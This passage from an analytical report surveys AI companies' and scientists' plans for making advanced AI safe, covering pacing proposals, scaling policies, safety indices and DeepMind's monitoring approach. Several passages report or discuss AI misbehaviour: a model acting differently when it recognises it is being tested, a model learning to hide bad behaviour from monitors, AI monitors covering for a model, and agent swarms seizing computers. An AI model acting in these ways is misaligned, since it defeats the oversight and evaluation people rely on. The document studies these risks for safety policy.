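The race to the top explains how good practices spread, but not how to make superintelligence safe. The fullest sequence of steps from inside Anthropic is *The Checklist* (2024), alignment researcher Sam Bowman's own view of what success would involve. It divides the work into three stages around transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

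Bowman expected most of the work to come in the first stage, preparation. Anthropic has to keep access to frontier technology during it, because a shortage of compute, a failed training run or a missed breakthrough would leave its safety researchers without the models they need. In the second stage, the first transformative systems do much of the remaining alignment research under close supervision. In the third, the systems are broadly superhuman, and Anthropic tries to pass the big decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy. Bowman lists no tasks for this stage because he hopes Anthropic will no longer be making those decisions.

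The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on AI systems to do alignment research, but a treaty gives them years to do it. Nothing in Bowman's sequence provides comparable time. In a reply to *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum, one commenter doubted the alignment step because Bowman listed no concrete research bets that might plausibly solve the problem. The commenter wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between transformative AI and anything wildly superhuman. In his 2026 proposals, Amodei tries to gain some of that time, but he speaks of a year or two.

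### What Anthropic's own rules require

Anthropic's main internal rulebook is its Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew its earlier pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind.

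The rewritten policy relies on two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic reports its progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. Risk Reports, published every few months with some redactions, assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are, given the protections in place. The policy thus commits Anthropic more firmly to explaining its decisions in public than to making any particular decision.

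Mowshowitz values these reports because they often reveal facts that are alarming or embarrassing for the developers. But he thinks they work only when a company follows their spirit, and he doesn't see how to write requirements that a less willing company couldn't easily game. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, which he takes as proof that a company can file one plan for the law and follow another.

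### The three steps of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two developments had persuaded him that better safeguards were no longer enough. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, since Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

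Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

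He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
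- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The outside evaluators would have a desk, a badge, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. According to the article, the commitment's main limit is that it lets outsiders watch Anthropic without slowing it down.

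The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants an exemption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects legislation to take time and thinks companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. For the third step, he suggests a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. He thinks such a treaty is barely possible.

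President Trump responded that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, though it falls far short of limiting either side's research.

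### The first test of embedded evaluators

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast with AI's help. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. If the pace has doubled, AI doing AI research would account for about 40% of Anthropic's present rate of progress.

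The same article says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This may be consistent with Anthropic's promise, which allows it to protect sensitive information. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgement, and it makes METR's freedom to publish less useful. Mowshowitz thinks the leading companies did a good thing by letting evaluators in, but that none has given them the full access an employee has. Companies have trade secrets to protect even when they have no misconduct to hide.

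### The five principles of November

The second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its principles in detail. Anthropic has already taken some related steps, but Amodei calls them experiments and does not promise to make them permanent.

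| Principle | What the law would require | Related step at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks when training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, as well as at release, and report serious incidents | Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off an assessment before each more powerful training run |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers check for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | It is holding back new frontier releases until it detects misuse better |
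| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them, as some banks admit supervisors | It has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | It is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Authorities can block a model whose capabilities outrun its safeguards | It has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The second and fifth principles are the strongest, because a regulator could stop training and internal use as well as a release. That goes much further than asking companies to publish their own assessments, and it would also address accidents like OpenAI's in July. Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests but notes that the main developers already test their models, so the law's value would depend on what happens after a bad result. He wants Anthropic to explain how to attach consequences to the tests.

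Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor, so that states can go further in most areas. Companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The United States would also block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to remote data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that the White House may respond coldly even with a Democratic Congress.

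### The waiting period

Amodei distinguishes using AI to assist research from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's AI cannot yet do the second but may be able to soon. He proposes a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, during which people would study a new model before it helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt.

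A fixed wait matters more as the rest of the cycle gets faster. Suppose a company trains a model, waits, and only then uses it to design and train the next. The number of generations in a year is at most 365 / (T + w), where T is the length of a training run and w is the wait, both in days.

| Wait | Generations a year if training takes 90 days | Generations a year if training takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
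| None | 4.1 | 26 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 13 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.5 |

At today's training times, Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely change the pace. If training took only two weeks, the 90-day wait would cut the number of generations by more than 85%. Any fixed wait would also rule out the runaway growth that Ord describes, because each generation would take at least as long as the wait.

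The formula probably overstates the effect, because a company can start designing a new model with the help of older ones while the latest one waits. The rule also limits how often models improve but not by how much. A developer with more chips could make each improvement larger, and one that kept each improvement small could argue that none of its models was "much more capable" than the last. The agency would need a definition that counted small improvements together.

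The exemption for safety work is hard to apply because some research, such as work on making a model follow instructions, improves safety and also makes the model more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Embedded evaluators could examine disputed projects, but they would need the kind of access that developers have been slow to give.

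### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It may delay further if it is dissatisfied with its progress by then. Small-scale research continues. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

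Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short compared with the year or two he wanted in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

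Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches points out, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, before presenting it as a safety measure in November. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, though, so the schedule probably did slip. One delay does not show whether Anthropic would do the same again if a competitor used the time to overtake it.

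### Thresholds instead of compute caps

Amodei would control the pace by letting regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would not cap compute. A qualified body would set the thresholds, and his essay doesn't suggest values for them. One candidate for that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre.

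This preference is reasonable because a fixed compute cap allows more capable models as software improves, and it applies equally to well-protected and poorly protected models. Under Amodei's rule, a company that solved a safety problem could continue, so it would have a reason to work on the problem. But nobody has a unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability. Regulators would also have to judge a model's abilities before anyone trains it, which is also a difficulty for ControlAI's prohibitions.

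*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on research to make models more capable. Each company would disclose how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to this research. They estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Auditors can measure the use of chips more easily than they can measure safety, but measuring chip use doesn't show whether the resulting models are dangerous.

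The two methods could work together. Less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to put it into effect. The 60-to-90-day wait is specific enough to write into a bill, but Leicht's complaint still applies to the fifth principle, pacing itself.

### Why not pause?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not do so safely.

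The argument about China is less decisive than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Like the AI Futures Project, the article expects an American slowdown to slow China too, and it concludes that the United States could pace its companies unilaterally without necessarily losing its lead. This supports Amodei's plan, but it also weakens his first objection to a short American pause. A long pause would be different, because Chinese developers would eventually be able to advance without following American work.

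Mowshowitz notes that the objection seems to concern a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would still oppose a pause, his case rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safety. Mowshowitz finds that the essay explains neither that confidence nor how Anthropic would discover it was misplaced. The same gap appeared in 2023, when Anthropic promised to raise the alarm in the pessimistic case but did not say what evidence would be enough.

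People who want a ban can also use Amodei's September argument against him. If current models are a rich source of insight into alignment, researchers could keep studying them during a halt. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would let people keep using existing models. Amodei could reply that the dangerous problems may appear only in stronger models, as Anthropic argued in 2023. A few more months of work on today's models might help settle this disagreement.

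Larsen and Dean support pacing but think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put Plan A or a worldwide halt in place. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Infobae, Amodei's diagnosis is much the same as Coxon's, but he makes a real slowdown depend on other companies and governments.

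### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and now co-chairs the president's science council, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit its own business. In August 2026 he called the federal testing that Amodei supports a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

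His most specific complaint is about a bill that he says Anthropic wrote and is promoting in Congress. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that leading models now use about 100 times as much. He adds that a startup that retrains a freely available model above the threshold would presumably have to follow all the rules. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more revenue.

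OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* takes up the charge that Amodei's call to pace AI is meant to hurt competitors. It calls the timing suspicious because Google's Gemini 4 models had just caught up with Anthropic's. That suspicion may apply to the second essay, but Amodei made his main argument on 12 September, before Google announced Gemini 4.

Amodei says the rules should apply only to frontier companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lower hurdles for smaller developers. He also argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. He would keep Anthropic liable even when it obeyed the rules, let states impose stricter ones, and let regulators stop its training runs, which would be odd choices for a company seeking protection.

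Sacks nevertheless has a strong point about the threshold. Like the Sanders–Casar pause, which uses the same figure, the bill would cover models far behind today's best. This would contradict Amodei's aim of sparing smaller companies. Congress could fix the problem and keep the rest of the law by raising the threshold regularly, or by adding a test of revenue or research spending that exempts startups adapting someone else's model.

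## Joint roadmaps from scientists

Documents written jointly by people from rival companies, universities and countries are harder to dismiss as attempts to shape the rules in one company's favour than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own plans are. But a large group can publish only what all its members will accept, and these documents tend to be clearer about the dangers than about who should stop doing what.

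### What to research

In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese institutions. The paper urged people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans across many critical fields within the current decade or the next.

Their research agenda begins with problems that need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI. Developers have to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing answers, keep them predictable in new situations, and understand how they reach decisions. The rest would help governments limit the damage if safety methods fail. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to tell whether a model would use them, and defences against misuse.

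Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on these problems, a share they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They did not estimate what solving the problems would cost, and said nobody knew whether technical work could solve them in time.

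The Singapore government has since brought together more than 100 people each year to work out a shared research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) grouped the research into assessment, development and control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a separate fourth part, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

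| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Estimate how likely and how severe a harm is | Test how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Development | Build a system that behaves as intended | Keep weapons-related material out of the training data |
| Control | Monitor a finished system and intervene | Filter its answers |
| Resilience | Prepare society for failures | Screen commercial orders for DNA |

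The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as staff of MIRI and ControlAI, which want to stop some of those companies' main projects. They could agree because they left out policy research. For example, a better test for dangerous capabilities is useful whether the next step is to ban a system or release it.

Even on research, the 2026 contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, which leaves the hardest choices to funders. Casper and colleagues also warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that does not make AI safer overall. Better methods of overseeing strong systems, for example, could encourage developers to build systems that people can no longer monitor themselves. A company that had promised a third of its budget to safety could meet much of that target with such work.

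Casper and colleagues add that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies do it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which 29 national governments back. It summarises the evidence on AI risks without recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support. According to Casper and colleagues, the report finds growing evidence of capabilities that could undermine human control, but concludes that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. The 2026 edition also covers models that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

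The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave a serious risk unaddressed until it is too late. The report does not specify how much evidence should be enough to act.

### Rules that tighten automatically

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues had proposed one way to handle this dilemma. Governments would write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Until such laws existed, companies would make "if-then" commitments to adopt specific safety measures if their tests found particular dangerous capabilities.

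Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy and halt work on them until adequate protections existed. Developers would have to prove their systems safe through safety cases, and outside auditors would have deep access to models from the start of development.

Automatic triggers appeal mainly because people can support them without agreeing about timelines. Someone who expects slow progress also expects the strict rules to stay inactive. The idea had support among specialists too. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes a scheme for developers to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said AGI labs should do this.

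A trigger works only if the test behind it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so thresholds need large safety margins. The problem has grown since then. Casper and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded the test results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. A model that behaves better during tests could keep a trigger from going off.

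Casper and colleagues note that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect. Some of these revisions may have been sensible, but a threshold does not trigger a response automatically if the company that set it can change it. Setting thresholds in law would make them harder to change, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

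Timing is also difficult because safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI can complete at first doubled about every 7 months, but has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. The table shows the task length at which a government would have to start preparing to have its safeguards ready by the time AI can complete a month-long research project, which takes a person about 160 hours.

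| Time needed to prepare | If task length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 40 hours |
| 1 year | 49 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 15 hours | 38 minutes |

The best systems already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. At the recent pace of progress, a trigger that allowed two years for preparation would already have gone off. Automatic rules save the time lawmakers would spend debating, but governments still have to hire inspectors and build monitoring equipment beforehand.

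### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, has 22 authors, again including Hinton and Bengio, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but they are much less sure that this would cause an intelligence explosion.

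Besides the diminishing returns that their estimate of r measures, a shortage of computing power could slow progress, because researchers need it to test new ideas. If those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. It might if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, but nobody has the data to tell whether they can.

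Training data is another possible limit. On current trends, internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers already get round this in mathematics and coding by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research also gives quick feedback, but fields such as biology may depend on slow real-world experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research well before they are superhuman at everything, which would give society more time to respond.

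Chan and colleagues still think the stakes justify urgent preparation, partly because AI may speed up threats more than defences. For example, AI could help design viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient.

The most developed of their three requests to policymakers is to find out what is happening inside the companies, which use their strongest models internally first. Existing reporting laws either cover this use poorly or do not specify what companies must measure. Governments could require figures on the share of research that AI produces, on how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and on incidents involving internal systems. Independent evaluators could test models before internal use or work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power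 plants.

Governments should also develop ways to slow or steer an intelligence explosion. For example, they could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

Governments should prepare to adapt by making emergency plans, improving medical defences and putting safeguards on their own use of AI. Citizens would need timely access to AI that could help them detect and contest unlawful government uses.

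Chan and colleagues address all of this advice to policymakers. They ask nothing of the companies directly, although several authors work for those companies, and they present most of the specific measures as options to "consider". Pachocki went further under his own name eight weeks later, proposing that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading companies had already made a narrower request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

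There were 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Nearly a quarter were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported that the total reached 1,324 within days. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

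In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz cites Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but weaker evidence of what the companies' staff as a whole think.

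OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What the signatories left unsaid

Mowshowitz thinks the letter won so many signatures because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the risk was or whether it was time to act. The letter distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction.

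Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter clause by clause. He thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind AI that replaces humanity. He also objected that a phrase about realising AI's potential treated the technology as a benefit that merely needed some care. Mowshowitz agreed that the drafters made the wording ambiguous on purpose, but thought they were right to.

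The signatories agreed on the wording despite large disagreements, as their comments show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could support building the tools, but they would probably disagree about when to use them and for how long.

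The signatories were appealing to a government that had already begun to intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that in the previous two months the Trump administration had restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could evidently block a release, but it had no agreed procedure for deciding when to do so, and blocking a release does not slow research inside a company.

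Five weeks after the letter, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the companies, in a text on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and called on the companies to arrange it themselves, although the employees had turned to government because no company could risk slowing down alone. Eight days later, Amodei offered to admit outside evaluators, a step that did not depend on anyone else acting first.

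### The documents as plans

The six questions from the opening section show how much these documents leave open.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues (2024) | Singapore Consensus (2025, 2026) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Chan and colleagues (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | National regulators, and companies until laws exist | Researchers and their funders | The US government | Policymakers |
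| What triggers action? | Capability milestones, without values | No trigger | No trigger | No fixed trigger |
| How much time is there? | Perhaps this decade or the next | Months or years before a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible | Automated AI research may be close | Months-long AI research projects perhaps automated by mid-2028 |
| How hard is alignment? | May need breakthroughs | Many open problems, no shared estimate | No position | Using AI to oversee AI is unsolved |
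| Whose cooperation? | Mainly national governments, helped by international agreements | Rival companies and countries, on safety research | An unspecified group of countries | Competing states |
| What ends the restrictions? | Adequate protections | No restrictions | No condition | No condition |

Bengio and colleagues come closest to a full plan. They name the powers governments need and say a halt should last until protections are adequate, but they leave regulators to decide what counts as adequate. None of the documents is an end-to-end plan, because none describes a final state in which people either build superintelligence safely or give it up.

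Joint roadmaps are more useful as parts of other plans. Automatic triggers need measurements that companies do not yet have to report, and Chan and colleagues' reporting rules would supply some of them. Any treaty would need a way to verify compliance, and Casper and colleagues say that chips could reliably report who is running what, and how much, without exposing the owner's secrets. They count this among the "areas of mutual interest" on which competitors can work together, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Their contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their agreement does not bind their employers, but it makes it harder for the American or Chinese government to claim that such tools serve only the other side.

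Partly because of the signatures on the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo revised his estimates of which plan the world would follow and became more optimistic. He stressed that the estimates were guesses and that he had also considered other recent evidence.

Chinese participation is thinner in documents about slowing AI development. The September paper lists no Chinese affiliations, and the July letter came from staff of American companies. This may have more to do with who organised the documents than with any refusal to take part, since the Chinese researchers who co-wrote the 2024 paper supported powers to license and halt AI development. But they were academics, and these documents don't show whether researchers at ByteDance or Alibaba would accept limits on their own work. Washington and Beijing would have to find that out in official talks.

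## The charge that AI developers have no adequate plan

Critics say that no AI company has published an account of how it would make superintelligence safe. They accept that the leading companies have safety policies, research agendas and testing teams, but say these deal mostly with present models and the next few, while several of the companies are trying to build far more powerful systems.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says the industry has convinced itself that it can work out how to control superintelligence on the fly, and "thus has no remotely adequate plan". It adds that even if alignment were solved, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. It guesses that the chief executives understand this and carry on because each thinks he is a lesser evil than his rivals.

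Astral Codex Ten extends the charge to everyone else. Most proposals amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting to events, and none of these helps much if people can't describe what a good outcome would look like.

### What the companies' own staff say

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. The replies from colleagues who stayed are probably better evidence for the charge than his resignation, since they had more reason to defend the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" to do so, according to Rediff's *Top AI Researcher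 Resigns From Anthropic, Alleges Reckless Race To Superintelligence* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports similar comments from Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men were giving their own views on social media, but Hubinger is in a good position to know, and what he admitted is almost exactly what the critics allege.

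Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also made this complaint. He resigned about a week after Coxon. According to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*, he called the current understanding of how to train AI to want what people want "extremely rudimentary".

### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic version of the charge comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by Aguirre's Future of Life Institute. For the latest edition, released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each domain grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

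| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

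Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry, and Anthropic's grade for it was a full letter below its next-lowest grade. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They doubted that monitoring a model or studying its internal workings would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

These grades partly measure disclosure. The institute concedes that companies control what they publish, which makes it hard to tell a poor strategy from a secret one. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and a company that published nothing would probably fail whatever its private plans. Disclosure explains much less about the grades of the top three companies, which did fairly well on information sharing but still got a D or D+ on existential safety.

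The grades also measure more than plans. Only one of the four indicators in the domain concerns whether a company has published a credible, detailed strategy for catastrophic risks. The others cover monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers. Reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's D+ reflects the missing plan. A company could raise its grade by publishing more research, even if it made no progress on a plan.

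The Future of Life Institute also campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call for such a ban. That indicator counts towards information sharing, so it does not affect the existential-safety grades. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, though some have strong views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the institute's website.

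The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI and Anthropic made their autumn proposals. The institute had complained that companies endorsed a coordinated pause without saying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would judge. Amodei's waiting period and Pachocki's limit on perplexity partly address the trigger, but neither man has set a threshold.

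### Google DeepMind's approach

Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, the best evidence against the charge is a long technical paper from Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It plans for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and explains its assumptions about how such AI will arrive and how each assumption shapes the approach.

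| Assumption | What follows for safety work |
|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human level | People cannot supervise the strongest systems alone, so AI has to help |
| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Developers need methods that they can add quickly to existing training |
| AI research could plausibly become self-accelerating | AI may have to take over some of the safety work |
| Capabilities will not jump far without a large increase in compute or research effort | Developers can test methods on each generation and plan a few steps ahead |

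Shah and colleagues then set out two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the intended goals. The main obstacle is that people may be unable to tell whether a more capable system's work is good, so the researchers propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge it. For example, two copies of a model could look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. If one copy slipped in a subtle error, the other would have a reason to expose it. Developers would train the model on these judgements and search for unusual situations where it might still behave badly.

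The second line of defence assumes that the training has failed. Developers would treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy. They would restrict its access, keep records, and have a monitor that uses little compute pass suspicious actions to a more capable one. Restricting access partly answers the reviewers' objection about detection, because it can prevent harm that a monitor would only detect. But Shah and colleagues warn against training a model on what its monitor catches, since the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour.

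They also describe four arguments that a developer might use in a safety case.

- **Inability.** The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They expected this argument to stop working soon.
- **Supervision.** The developer would notice harmful behaviour and stop it. This fails if the AI monitors are misaligned too and cover for the model.
- **Incentives.** Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model probably has it. Nobody knows how to show that training covered enough situations.
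- **Understanding.** Researchers know the model's workings well enough to certify it. They are far from being able to do this.

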